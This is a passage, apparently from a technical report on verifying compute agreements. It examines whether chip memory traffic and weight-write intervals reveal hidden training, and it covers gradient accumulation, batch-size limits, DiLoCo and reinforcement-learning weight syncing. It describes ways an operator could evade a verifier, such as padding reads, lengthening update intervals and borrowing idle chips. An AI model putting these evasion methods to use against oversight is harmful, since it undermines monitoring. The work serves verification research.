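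Some serving systems already switch models often. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets many models share a pool of GPUs. Alibaba Cloud, which uses it in a commercial service, reports up to seven models on one GPU and switching times below a second. Aegaeon can switch models after any token, so the same memory could receive new weights several times a minute. Switching would write the same few sets of values repeatedly, whereas an optimizer step produces values that the memory has never held. A verifier who sees only the timing of the writes can't tell whether the values are new.

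Operators may also move weights between GPUs without changing the model. *OServe* (2026) redistributes a model across a group of GPUs when the mix of requests changes. Reloading the model would take minutes, so the GPUs send one another the weights over their fast links. To a monitor, this would look much like GPUs exchanging new weights after an optimizer step.

The most frequent weight writes come from mixture-of-experts models running on GPUs with too little memory to hold them. The server keeps most of the experts in ordinary memory and copies one to the GPU when a token needs it, overwriting another expert. Bacon, Calanzone and Larouche (2026) measured this in *Fewer Expert Transfers Without Changing Routing* using OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. In eight of its layers, the GPU had room for 32 of the 64 experts. With the usual rule of replacing the expert that has gone unused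 longest, the server copied 9.6 experts per token on average, each 12.6 megabytes, and produced 38.3 tokens per second.

That is 4.6 gigabytes of weight writes per second into about 3.2 gigabytes of space, so the average slot received a new expert every 0.7 seconds, nearly 30 times as often as V3's optimizer overwrote its weights. Yet the model never changed, and its outputs were the same as when every expert was on the GPU. OLMoE uses about 2 gigabytes of weights for each token, so the copying alone would lower the read-write ratio to roughly 17 to 1, even for a single user.

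Better software reduces these writes but doesn't eliminate them. Bacon and colleagues calculated that replacing the expert whose next use is furthest away would cut the copies to 4.6 per token, but this requires knowing future requests. *Every Expert Counts* (2026) reports similar behavior with compressed experts. With room for 16 of OLMoE's 64 experts per layer, the server copied 21.44 GiB to the GPU to produce 128 tokens. The GPU had reserved 1.84 GiB in total, so the average slot received more than eleven experts in about seven seconds.

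Operators of large clusters have less need to move experts, since they can usually spread all of them over enough chips. But *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) considers the practice for servers with several GPUs, including cases where all the experts would fit. An agreement could ban it on monitored chips, and the main drawback would be the need for extra memory. Bacon and colleagues' server was 22 percent slower than one with every expert on the GPU. Chips that generate text for reinforcement learning also receive weights regularly, and a ban on moving experts would not change that.

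### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a verifier flagged every chip whose read-write ratio fell below 10 to 1. It would flag V3's training, which is well under the limit, and would not flag decode with either of the Llama models. But it would also flag decode with OPT-1.3B, model loading, and every prefill measurement from the H100 and the GB10. A limit of 3 to 1 would still catch V3, whose estimated ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.7. It would not flag the GB10 or decode with any of the four H100 models, but it would still flag prefill with the OPT models and, if the estimate is right, prefill of long prompts with a 70-billion-weight model.

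Averaging over time helps when the same chip does both prefill and decode. Recasens and colleagues found that decode took at least 95 percent of the time, so the ratio for their complete workload was between 8 and 34 to 1, depending on the model, though their prompts were short. Niu and colleagues also point to systems such as DistServe and Splitwise that separate prefill from decode. If an operator gives prefill its own machines, the ratio on those machines may stay at a few to one all day, and averaging over a longer period won't make them look like decode machines. The operator could declare which machines do prefill, but those would then be the obvious place to hide training.

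The ratio is more useful for checking a narrower claim, that a chip only decodes for a large model. If that chip's ratio stayed near 2 to 1 for an hour, the verifier would have good reason to inspect it. This check works only if the operator doesn't manipulate the ratio, and a training program can raise it fairly easily by reading data it doesn't need. By the earlier estimate, each of V3's chips wrote about 2,700 gigabytes per step and used only about 12 percent of its memory bandwidth. Reading 27,000 gigabytes per step instead of 5,400 would raise the ratio to 10 to 1 and still use less than half of the bandwidth. The extra reads would use more energy and probably slow training somewhat. Matching Llama-2-13B's 42 to 1 would be much harder, because the reads would lengthen each step from 20 seconds to about 35.

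## Large batches and gradient accumulation

Extra reads change a training run's read-write ratio but not the number of times it overwrites the weights. An operator can reduce that number by raising the batch size, an ordinary training setting. Larger batches mean fewer updates, spaced further apart, but past a certain size they start to waste data and computing time.

### What sets the write interval

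Suppose a run uses $D$ tokens in total, with $B$ tokens in each batch, and processes $R$ tokens per second. The write interval $T$ and the number of times the run overwrites each weight, $W$, are

$$T = \frac{B}{R} \qquad\qquad W = \frac{D}{B}$$

For example, DeepSeek-V3's batches of 62.9 million tokens, processed at 3.16 million tokens per second, give an interval of 20 seconds. Multiplying the two formulas gives $TW = D/R$, the length of the run.

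An operator can lengthen the interval by lowering $R$ or raising $B$. On 256 chips instead of 2,048, V3 would have updated its weights about every 160 seconds, if each chip had worked at the same speed. If all 2,048 chips had spent only a tenth of their time on training, in short slices between serving users, the interval would have been about 200 seconds. Using fewer chips or sharing them lengthens the run by the same factor as the interval and leaves the number of overwrites unchanged. A larger batch also reduces the number of overwrites, and it doesn't lengthen the run if the model still learns as much from each token.

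### Accumulating gradients

A chip can process only so many tokens in one pass, because it has to keep their activations for the backward pass. Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on one H200. Even with their memory-saving method, the chip could handle 8,192 tokens at once but ran out of memory at 16,384. To build a batch of millions of tokens, an operator spreads it over many chips and usually has each chip accumulate gradients as well:

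1. The program clears a gradient buffer, which has one number for every weight in the chip's share of the model.
2. The chip runs a micro-batch forward and backward. When it has a layer's gradient, it reads that layer's running total from the buffer, adds the new gradient and writes the sum back.
3. It repeats this for every other micro-batch in the batch, always using the same weights.
4. The chips combine their totals over the network. The optimizer reads the result and overwrites the weights.

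The buffer is large. *AGoQ* (2026), which proposes storing gradients in fewer bits, notes that gradients have the same dimensions as the weights. Stored at two bytes each, the gradients took up about 15 gigabytes for the model that Kukreja and colleagues trained. NVIDIA's report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a more typical setup for large runs, with four-byte gradients and two-byte working weights. The buffer is then twice as large as the weights. For DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, the report gives 36.4 gigabytes per GPU for weights and gradients together, so the gradients would take about 24 gigabytes.

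During accumulation, the chip therefore keeps rewriting a gradient buffer at least as large as its local weights, while the weights stay unchanged. By the earlier estimate, V3's chips added to their buffers about 120 times per step, or six times a second. If DeepSeek had doubled the batch by doubling the number of micro-batches, the weights would have changed every 40 seconds, but the chips would still have rewritten the buffers at the same rate. The read-write ratio would have stayed near 2 to 1, because nearly all of the memory traffic grows with the number of tokens.

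A verifier who mistook the buffer for the weights would get the write interval wrong by a factor of 120. But the buffer is still useful evidence, because ordinary serving doesn't compute gradients, and a monitor that can see addresses can distinguish the two kinds of memory traffic. A chip writes a KV cache entry once and then reads it many times, whereas it reads and rewrites each position in a gradient buffer in turn. Seeing the gradient buffer pattern would show that the chip is computing gradients, but not that anyone is using them to change the weights.

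Like the optimizer state, the buffer can be sharded. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion weights, which Motif Technologies trained on chips that share gradients after every micro-batch. Each chip keeps running totals only for its own portion of the model, which come to about 19 gigabytes for the experts, judging from the published dimensions. As with Trinity Large, the chips also rewrite weights that haven't changed, but they do so more often in some layers than in others. In 22 of the 51 expert layers, they keep the copies they collect from one another until the next optimizer step. In the other 29, they discard the copies after each forward pass and collect them again for every micro-batch. A monitor that only timed writes would therefore record very different intervals for different layers.

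### Training without the buffer

An operator might try to eliminate the gradient buffer. In Kukreja and colleagues' method, the chip applies the optimizer to each small piece of the gradient as soon as that piece is computed, and never writes the gradient to HBM. This cuts the update's memory traffic from 16 bytes per weight to 12. *Sonar-MoE* (2026) updates a whole block of experts at a time during the backward pass, then frees that block's gradients. OLMoE's expert gradients would take up 12.9 gigabytes if they were all kept until the end of the step. The method still updates attention weights and some others at the end of the step.

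These methods save the most memory when the chip updates the weights after every pass. Kukreja and colleagues acknowledge that accumulating gradients over micro-batches needs a buffer the size of the gradient, which cancels the memory savings. Without accumulation, the interval between weight writes can't be longer than one pass. In their main test, with 512 tokens per update, the chip overwrote the weights about nine times a second.

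Kukreja and colleagues add gradients directly to the running average that Muon already keeps, so an operator using Muon or a similar optimizer could perhaps accumulate gradients there instead of in a separate buffer. But that average also has one number per weight, and the chip would rewrite it just as often as the buffer.

The operator could instead keep some of the data in the server's ordinary memory. NVIDIA's software can move the optimizer state and master weights there after each step and bring them back before the next. For DeepSeek-V3, this frees 15 to 20 gigabytes per GPU and adds only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to a step. Moving the data this way would not hide the update, however, because all of it must be written back to HBM once per step.

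Moving data in this way also gives operators an innocent reason to update weights less often. *MLP-Offload* (2025) describes a system that trained a 40-billion-weight model on four H100s by keeping part of the training state in slower storage. Each update was slow, so in the experiments the system accumulated gradients over up to 16 passes, which raised the batch from 32 samples to up to 512.

### The limit on batch size

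The gradient from one batch estimates the gradient over all the training data. With small batches the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch size makes each update almost twice as useful. Once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch size again doubles the computation but barely improves the update.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, called the turning point the critical batch size, $B_c$. In their model, the number of steps $S$ and the number of training examples $E$ (tokens, for a language model) needed to reach a given level of performance are

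$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_c}{B}\right) \qquad\qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_c}\right)$$

Here $S_{\min}$ is the number of steps needed with extremely large batches, $E_{\min}$ is the number of tokens needed with extremely small ones, and the critical batch size is $B_c = E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. At the critical size, training takes $2S_{\min}$ steps and $2E_{\min}$ tokens. With $B = 9B_c$, it takes $1.11\,S_{\min}$ steps and $10\,E_{\min}$ tokens. Each weight is therefore overwritten 44 percent fewer times than at the critical size, but training takes five times as many tokens.

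| Batch size | Write interval at fixed throughput | Overwrites per weight | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B_c$ | 1× | 100% | 1× |
| $3B_c$ | 3× | 67% | 2× |
| $9B_c$ | 9× | 56% | 5× |
| $99B_c$ | 99× | 51% | 50× |

Increasing the batch beyond the critical size can cut the number of overwrites by at most half. If an operator adds enough chips to finish in the same time, the interval between overwrites can at most double, because it equals the length of the run divided by the number of steps. At $9B_c$ with five times the chips, V3's interval would have grown from 20 seconds to only 36, assuming its actual batch was at the critical size.

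McCandlish and colleagues derived this from a simplified model of training with a plain optimizer, and admitted to "many unfounded assumptions". In their tests on image recognition, video games and a fairly small language task, it predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a newer formula, in which the number of steps still falls much more slowly once the batch passes a critical size.

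For language models, the critical size seems to depend mainly on the amount of training data. Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula $B_c = 22.91\,D^{0.47}$ to experiments in 2024, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses it to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens. For 152 billion tokens, the formula gives a critical size of about 4 million tokens. For V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, it gives about 35 million, a little over half the batch that DeepSeek used. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that V3's batch was roughly at the critical size rather than far below it.

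The same formula implies that longer runs overwrite their weights more times in total. If developers always train at the critical batch size, the number of updates grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, from about 37,000 updates for 152 billion tokens to about 420,000 for 14.8 trillion.

### Measuring the limit on OLMo

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct measurements of the critical batch size. Merrill and colleagues took saved copies of a partly trained model from OLMo, a family of language models with public weights and training data, and continued training from each copy with several batch sizes. Earlier researchers had estimated the critical size from the noise in the gradients, as McCandlish and colleagues suggested, or had trained many models from scratch.

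Each branch ran for 2 billion tokens. When the researchers multiplied the batch size by $k$, they multiplied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by $\sqrt{k}$. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose final loss (a measure of prediction error) was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch size. They chose this tolerance arbitrarily, and the method assumes that branches with equal losses after 2 billion tokens would stay equal.

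They found that the critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, then leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The noise-based estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model they didn't follow the same curve.

These results suggested starting with small batches and enlarging them as training went on. Merrill and colleagues tried this with the 1-billion-weight model. They started with 1,024 documents per batch and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. Pretraining ended at 608 billion tokens and was followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training, during which the learning rate fell to zero.

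| Batch schedule | Steps saved | Loss after pretraining | Loss after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 documents throughout | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 documents throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

The 43 percent reduction matches the schedule, which works out to about 89,000 steps instead of 157,000. The model was also slightly better. An operator could therefore use a better schedule to remove almost half of the overwrites without making the model worse.

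The run with large batches throughout is more worrying for a verifier. It took 75 percent fewer steps than the small-batch run, and its final loss was only 0.002 higher, well inside the tolerance of 0.01. It did somewhat worse on question-answering tasks. Merrill and colleagues ran each schedule only once, so such small differences may not mean much, but a fourfold reduction in overwrites evidently did little damage to the model.

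### Larger batches with newer optimizers

The critical batch size also depends on the optimizer, as *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports that Muon's critical batch size was at least comparable to AdamW's for a model with 320 million weights, and that Muon's advantage in loss widened as batches grew.

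*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) tested this on much larger models and included SOAP, which, like Muon, works on whole matrices of weights. When the batch size increased from a baseline of 25 million tokens to 100 million, training with Muon and SOAP remained stable and efficient, while AdamW's results got worse.

In one comparison, researchers trained a model with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens. Tripling the batch to 75 million tokens reduced the number of updates from about 119,000 to about 40,000, not counting a short period of smaller batches at the start. With the Muon optimizer, the model's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.9 in coding and from 82.5 to 81.5 in mathematics. Mixture-of-experts models may tolerate large batches especially well, because each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens.

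Khona and colleagues started the larger-batch runs at 2 million tokens and doubled the batch size in stages. At constant throughput, growing the batch from 2 million to 75 million tokens makes the interval between weight updates about 36 times longer within a single run. A verifier who measured the interval in the first days could badly underestimate its later length.

### The case for small batches

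Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) argue for smaller batches in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*. They attribute the instability often associated with small batches to badly chosen optimizer settings. Adam's running average of squared gradients normally covers a fixed number of steps. They make it cover a fixed number of tokens instead, so it spans more steps when batches are smaller.

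With this change, they trained a model with 30 million weights on batches ranging from one sequence of 512 tokens to 4,096 sequences. Every optimizer they tried did best with one sequence per batch. Training on 600 million tokens this way overwrites each weight about 1.2 million times, compared with fewer than 300 times at the largest batch size. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, Adam with one sequence per batch did better than a standard setup with 512, although they had not tuned the standard setup themselves.

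Marek and colleagues advise most developers to use the smallest batch that keeps the chip busy and to avoid accumulation. Small batches would make training much easier to detect from memory reads and writes. But they make an exception for training on several devices with multiple copies of the model, where the connections between copies are a bottleneck. They also say that keeping a large cluster busy can take many millions of tokens per batch. Developers are therefore least likely to switch to small batches for frontier runs, which are the most important runs to detect under an agreement.

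### How long a verifier must watch

A single overwrite could come from loading a model, so a verifier needs to observe at least two. Watching for two full intervals guarantees that the verifier sees two overwrites if the steps are regular. The table gives the intervals for a model like V3, assuming the same speed per chip.

| Tokens per batch | Interval on 2,048 chips | Interval on 256 chips |
|---|---|---|
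| 62.9 million (V3) | 20 seconds | 2.7 minutes |
| 100 million | 32 seconds | 4.2 minutes |
| 566 million (nine times V3) | 3 minutes | 24 minutes |

An hour of observation is long enough to include an update in every case in the table. Five seconds at a random moment would include the start of one of V3's updates only about a quarter of the time.

An operator who knew about the hour could try to make the interval between updates, $T$, longer still. The 2018 model implies a minimum duration for such a run. Training needs at least $S_{\min}$ sequential updates, so it must last at least $T \times S_{\min}$ however many chips it uses. If V3's batch was at the critical size, $S_{\min}$ is half of its 243,000 steps, and updating once an hour would stretch the run from 54 days to about 14 years. If a better optimizer made the critical size ten times as large, the minimum would be about 22,000 steps,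 or two and a half years. These estimates apply the model to batches far larger than anyone has tested, but they suggest that accumulation alone can't hide a frontier pretraining run from a verifier who watches for a few hours. Training at several sites that exchange updates infrequently doesn't avoid this limit by itself, because each site still updates its own weights between exchanges.

Shorter runs are much easier to hide. DeepSeek adapted V3 to longer texts in 2,000 steps, which would take 83 days at one step per hour. An operator fine-tuning a model in 100 steps could make one update a day and finish in just over three months, if the chips could accumulate gradients for that long without attracting attention. To catch this from the weights alone, a verifier would have to watch them for two days or compare their values on different days. The verifier could detect the gradient buffer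 much sooner, because the chip would still rewrite it at every micro-batch.

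## Training with infrequent synchronization: DiLoCo

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) postpones only the exchange of results between groups of chips, whereas gradient accumulation postpones the weight update itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind designed DiLoCo so that data centers with slow connections between them could train one model together. The groups may exchange nothing for minutes or hours, but each still overwrites its own weights at every optimizer step.

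### Two loops

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the original method on small language models. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and trains it on its own share of the data. In the inner loop, each group takes $H$ ordinary AdamW steps without contacting the other groups. The standard value of $H$ is 500. In the outer loop, the groups average their weight changes and use the average to update a shared copy of the weights, from which they all start the next round.

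Let $\theta^{(t-1)}$ be the shared weights at the start of round $t$, and $\theta_i^{(t)}$ the weights of group $i$ after its $H$ local steps. With $k$ groups, the average change is

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

This is called the outer gradient, because a second optimizer treats it as if it were a gradient. If that optimizer simply subtracted $\Delta^{(t)}$ from the old shared weights, the result would be the plain average of the replicas. Nesterov momentum, which also keeps a running sum $u$ of past outer gradients, worked better. In its usual form, with the constants that Douillard, Feng and colleagues chose, the update is

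$$u \leftarrow 0.9\,u + \Delta^{(t)} \qquad\qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - 0.7\left(\Delta^{(t)} + 0.9\,u\right)$$

The main experiment trained a model with 150 million weights on web text. After 24,000 ordinary steps, eight groups each took another 64,000 steps, in 128 rounds of 500. Each group processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. The table compares DiLoCo with other ways of continuing from the same partly trained model. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

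| Method | Steps | Exchanges between groups | Data used | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 64,000 | 0 | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight groups, exchanging gradients every step | 64,000 | 64,000 | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight groups with DiLoCo | 64,000 | 128 | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One group, eight times as many steps | 512,000 | 0 | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The second row shows ordinary data-parallel training, in which the replicas combine their gradients at every step. DiLoCo did slightly better with one five-hundredth as many exchanges. Yet the chips overwrote their weights almost equally often, 64,000 times with data parallelism and 64,128 times with DiLoCo, including the times each group loaded new shared weights after a round.

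Longer rounds made the model a little worse. With 1,000 local steps between exchanges, perplexity was 2.9 percent higher than with 50.

### From 150 million weights to 12 billion

The original DiLoCo exchanges the whole model at once, so the links between groups are idle most of the time and then carry as much data as in ordinary training. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads this traffic out by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers each, exchanging the fragments at different times, and letting the chips continue training while the data travels. It also compresses each number to four bits. Together, these changes cut the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100, and billion-weight models reached similar quality to those trained with data parallelism.

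The parts seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested overlapping training and communication without the fragments on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and training broke down within about 900 steps.

According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) showed that DiLoCo's performance improves predictably as models grow, and that DiLoCo can match or beat data-parallel training for the same amount of computation.

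The latest version from Google, Decoupled DiLoCo, no longer makes the groups wait for one another. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever groups are ready and sends back updated ones. The main experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026) used eight groups and 24 fragments. The groups exchanged each fragment once every 24 steps, so one was due at every step. Models with up to 9 billion weights performed about as well as those trained with data parallelism.

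*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. The connections between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can usually provide. This run is well past a laboratory demonstration, but it is not evidence that the method works at the largest scale, since DeepSeek-V3 has more than 50 times as many weights.

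### Exchanges per hour and writes per hour

If a local step takes 20 seconds, as in V3's pretraining, a 500-step round lasts 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes. The table also includes the 30-step rounds used for Streaming DiLoCo.

| Method, with 20-second steps | Optimizer overwrites of each weight per hour | Exchanges covering each weight per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 180 | 180 |
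| Decoupled DiLoCo, 24 local steps | 180 | 7.5 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 30 local steps | 180 | 6 |
| Original DiLoCo, 500 local steps | 180 | 0.36 |

Changing $H$ affects only the last column. The write interval is the length of one local step, so an operator can lengthen it only by taking fewer local steps per hour. The read-write ratio hardly changes with $H$, because the chip does the same work in each local step and the outer update happens once every 500 steps.

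Splitting a cluster into groups can lengthen the interval between steps if each group keeps the full batch size. If V3's 2,048 chips were split into eight groups of 256 and the groups divided the original batch among themselves, each group would still take a step about every 20 seconds. If each group instead used V3's full batch, the interval would be the 160 seconds calculated earlier for 256 chips, and a 54-day run would overwrite each replica's weights about 29,000 times. The eight groups together would then process 503 million tokens per local step, so the limits on useful batch size would apply again. DiLoCo already learned less from its data than the single group that took 512,000 steps, and Douillard, Feng and colleagues think this is because the outer updates have "effectively too large a batch size".

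DiLoCo makes weight writes more frequent than data-parallel training does over slow links. The gradients of a 12-billion-weight model take 24 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them once over a link of 2 to 5 gigabits per second takes 38 to 96 seconds, and data-parallel training would have to wait for that transfer at every step. Douillard reports that DiLoCo finished training more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have. If both needed about the same number of steps, DiLoCo's chips overwrote their weights more than 20 times as often.

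A verifier could still measure the wrong interval by watching the wrong copy of the weights. Besides its working weights, each group needs the shared weights from the start of the round, to calculate its change, and the outer optimizer's running sum. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues count five stored numbers per weight instead of the usual three, or 66 percent more memory. The shared copy is the same size as the working weights and has nearly the same values, but in the example above it would change only every 2 hours and 47 minutes, so an hour of monitoring might record no write to it.

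The chip reads the working weights in every forward and backward pass but needs the shared copy only for the outer update. Operators may also keep the shared copy off the chip. In the 2023 experiments, the outer update ran on a separate server without GPUs, and Streaming DiLoCo can store most of the additional data in the servers' ordinary memory. Decoupled DiLoCo copies the whole updated replica to ordinary memory after every local step, which leaves a second trace of each weight update.

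### Less traffic for a verifier to see

DiLoCo is a bigger problem for verifiers who rely on network traffic. In simulations of training across eight data centers, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data-parallel training. Its traffic is also steadier than the original DiLoCo's, because the fragments are nearly equal in size and one is due to be synchronized at every step. An operator could hide this traffic among ordinary data transfers much more easily than traffic from data-parallel training.

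The chips within a group still exchange data at every step, so taps on the cables between machines, as in Cankaya's proposed system, could pick up this traffic. But a group can be small, and Douillard, Feng and colleagues used machines with 16 GPUs each. If one machine holds a whole group, the cables outside it carry training traffic only once per round. The weights inside the machine would still be written at the usual rate, so a memory monitor would be most useful in this case, when network taps detect the least.

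A verifier would have to check many chips, though, and at the right times. Decoupled DiLoCo tested what it calls scavenging, in which a run borrows chips while they are free. A model with 2 billion weights trained on four permanent groups of chips, with up to twelve more groups joining and leaving to imitate a day-night cycle. With all twelve, training took 62 percent of the original time, and the model's test scores were about the same. A verifier who checked a borrowed chip only during the day might find it serving users, with no weight updates. When such a chip joins a run, it first loads the current weights, which looks like an ordinary model load until the first local steps.

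The groups don't need the same hardware either. In another test, the researchers combined two generations of Google's AI chips, and the slowest groups ran 18 percent behind the fastest even before any artificial delays were added. Chips in a single training run can therefore have different write intervals, so a verifier can't assume that two groups belong to separate runs just because they update at different times.

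### Replicas that no longer match

Data-parallel training leaves all replicas with the same weights after every step, so a verifier can compare hashes of the weights on chips that hold the same part of the model. Hashes taken after the same step should match, and a mismatch suggests a fault or undeclared work.

With DiLoCo, this check fails after the first local step because each group trains on different data. In the 20-second example, the replicas are identical for only about 20 seconds of each round. For the rest of the round, hashes don't help determine whether two chips are training the same model, because slightly different weights produce hashes as different as those of unrelated weights.

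Each replica keeps its own Adam averages throughout training, so the optimizer states differ even right after an exchange. Douillard, Feng and colleagues tried synchronizing these states too, but this tripled the data to send and brought no significant improvement.

A run can also continue when an exchange fails. When Douillard, Feng and colleagues randomly dropped half of the groups' contributions, the affected groups continued from their own weights, and perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent. In such a run, two replicas could easily remain different for 1,000 steps or more, even if the operator is honest.

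Newer versions make matches even rarer. Streaming DiLoCo synchronizes only one fragment of the model at a time, and some settings mix the incoming values with the group's own, so even this fragment can differ afterward. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces exact synchronization with an approximate form. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a fast group may load a fragment after a different number of local steps than a slow one. With 24 fragments of similar size, only about 4 percent of the model has just arrived from the central program at any moment, and the next local step changes that part too.

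Comparing the values would be more informative than comparing hashes, but the verifier would need to know how far honest replicas drift. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that the groups' changes were almost at right angles to one another. Two replicas that have each moved a distance $r$ from the shared weights would then be about $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart, farther from each other than from their starting point. The distance $r$ depends on the learning rate, the data and the number of local steps.

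Some exact checks still work with DiLoCo. Within a group, chips that hold the same part of the model should still match after each local step, so a verifier who knows the group's boundaries can compare them. In the original DiLoCo, the verifier can also compare groups immediately after an exchange. For Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's engineers built a log that records which groups contributed to each update and when each group loaded the result. Replaying a run with this log reproduces the weights bit for bit. A verifier could use the log to recompute part of a declared run from saved weights and the same data, then compare hashes. This is more work than comparing two chips, and the operator has to keep the log honestly.

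Under an agreement that allows only serving, chips serving the same version of a model should hold identical weights at all times, at least where they store the same part of the model in the same number format. If an operator secretly ran DiLoCo on them, the verifier could probably detect it by comparing the weights of two groups once, without waiting for an update. This comparison would miss data-parallel training, because its replicas change together. To detect that, the verifier would have to compare a chip's current weights with its earlier ones, which would also detect DiLoCo.

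## Systems that serve and learn at once

Comparing a chip's current weights with its earlier ones distinguishes training from serving only if serving leaves the weights unchanged, and in some systems it doesn't. Reinforcement learning systems repeatedly send new weights to machines that only generate text. Low-rank adapters store everything the model learns in a small block beside the main weights. Evolution strategies learn without computing gradients, and test-time training changes weights while the model is handling a request.

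### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually improve a language model further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as solving math problems or fixing software bugs, a program or another model scores each attempt, called a rollout, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating rollouts uses the same prefill and decode steps as serving, so separate machines running standard serving software can do it. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a 106-billion-weight model whose rollouts came from standard inference servers with added commands for replacing the weights.

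The generating machines need new weights because RL works best when the rollouts come from the current model or a very recent version. In the older arrangement, all the chips generate rollouts for a while, then all train on them. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) ran both at once on 128 H100s, with 48 chips generating and 80 training a model with 7 billion weights. After each optimizer step, the generating chips paused briefly mid-answer, loaded the new weights and continued. The model reached the same scores about twice as fast as with the older arrangement.

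The run had 1,000 optimizer steps, so the generating chips received new weights about 1,000 times. They overwrote their weights as often as the training chips did, although they never computed a gradient.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the trillion-weight model Kimi K2, has published *Checkpoint Engine*, its tool for weight synchronization. According to its documentation, the tool updates K2 across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds. In a benchmark on 256 chips, it took 16 seconds for K2 and 11 for DeepSeek-V3.1. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a faster method, which cut the transfer time for K2 from 53 seconds to 7.2.

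Long rollouts make the interval between transfers much longer. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) trained a model with 125 billion weights to fix software bugs, using one machine for training and three for generation, each with eight B200 chips. One round of generation and training took 22.4 minutes on average. After each step, the training machine took 15 to 18 seconds to send out about 260 gigabytes of weights. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the interval was about six minutes. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 763 seconds to generate a small batch and 74 seconds to reload the weights, or about 14 minutes in total if a reload follows every batch.

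These intervals are 18 to 67 times as long as V3's 20-second interval in pretraining. An hour of monitoring would still include at least two updates in each case. A five-second sample taken at a random moment from one of Yao and He's generating chips would overlap a transfer less than 2 percent of the time.

### What a generating chip reads and writes

A verifier using the read-write ratio would classify the same chip as serving. Yao and He report 2,850 tokens per second for each group of four generating chips, with about 77 rollouts in progress and each pass through the model producing 2.55 tokens per rollout. That works out to about 14 passes per second, or roughly 20,000 between weight updates. Each pass processes so many tokens that the chips read nearly all of the experts, so they read each weight about 20,000 times for every time they overwrite it. If the verifier averages over the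 whole round, the synchronization hardly affects the ratio. During the transfer, the ratio would drop sharply, as it does when a server loads any model.

Long tasks with many turns lower the read-write ratio in another way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week RL campaign by the company Reflection, which used about 10,500 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. When new weights arrived, the servers kept the existing KV caches until the end of the current turn, then recomputed the whole context with the new weights. Through much of the run, the servers processed more fresh input tokens than they generated. Processing input tokens, called prefill, can have a read-write ratio close to that of training.

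The number of bytes written in a transfer is also a poor measure of how much the weights have changed. LMSYS explains that with an ordinary broadcast, each generating GPU receives the experts for its whole group of GPUs and keeps only its own. In the test with K2, the groups had 32 GPUs, so each GPU received about 32 times as much data as it needed. The faster method sends each GPU only its own part and leaves the same weights in memory. According to *When Shards Fly* (2026), some systems stop generating while they overwrite the old weights in place. Others first collect the new weights in a separate area of memory while generation continues, so a monitor would record two sets of writes for one update.

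Most of the values written are the same as the ones they replace. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the weights of a 30-billion-weight model before and after each synchronization under five versions of RL. Fewer than 1 percent of the two-byte weights had changed, although more than 99 percent of the optimizer's four-byte master weights had.

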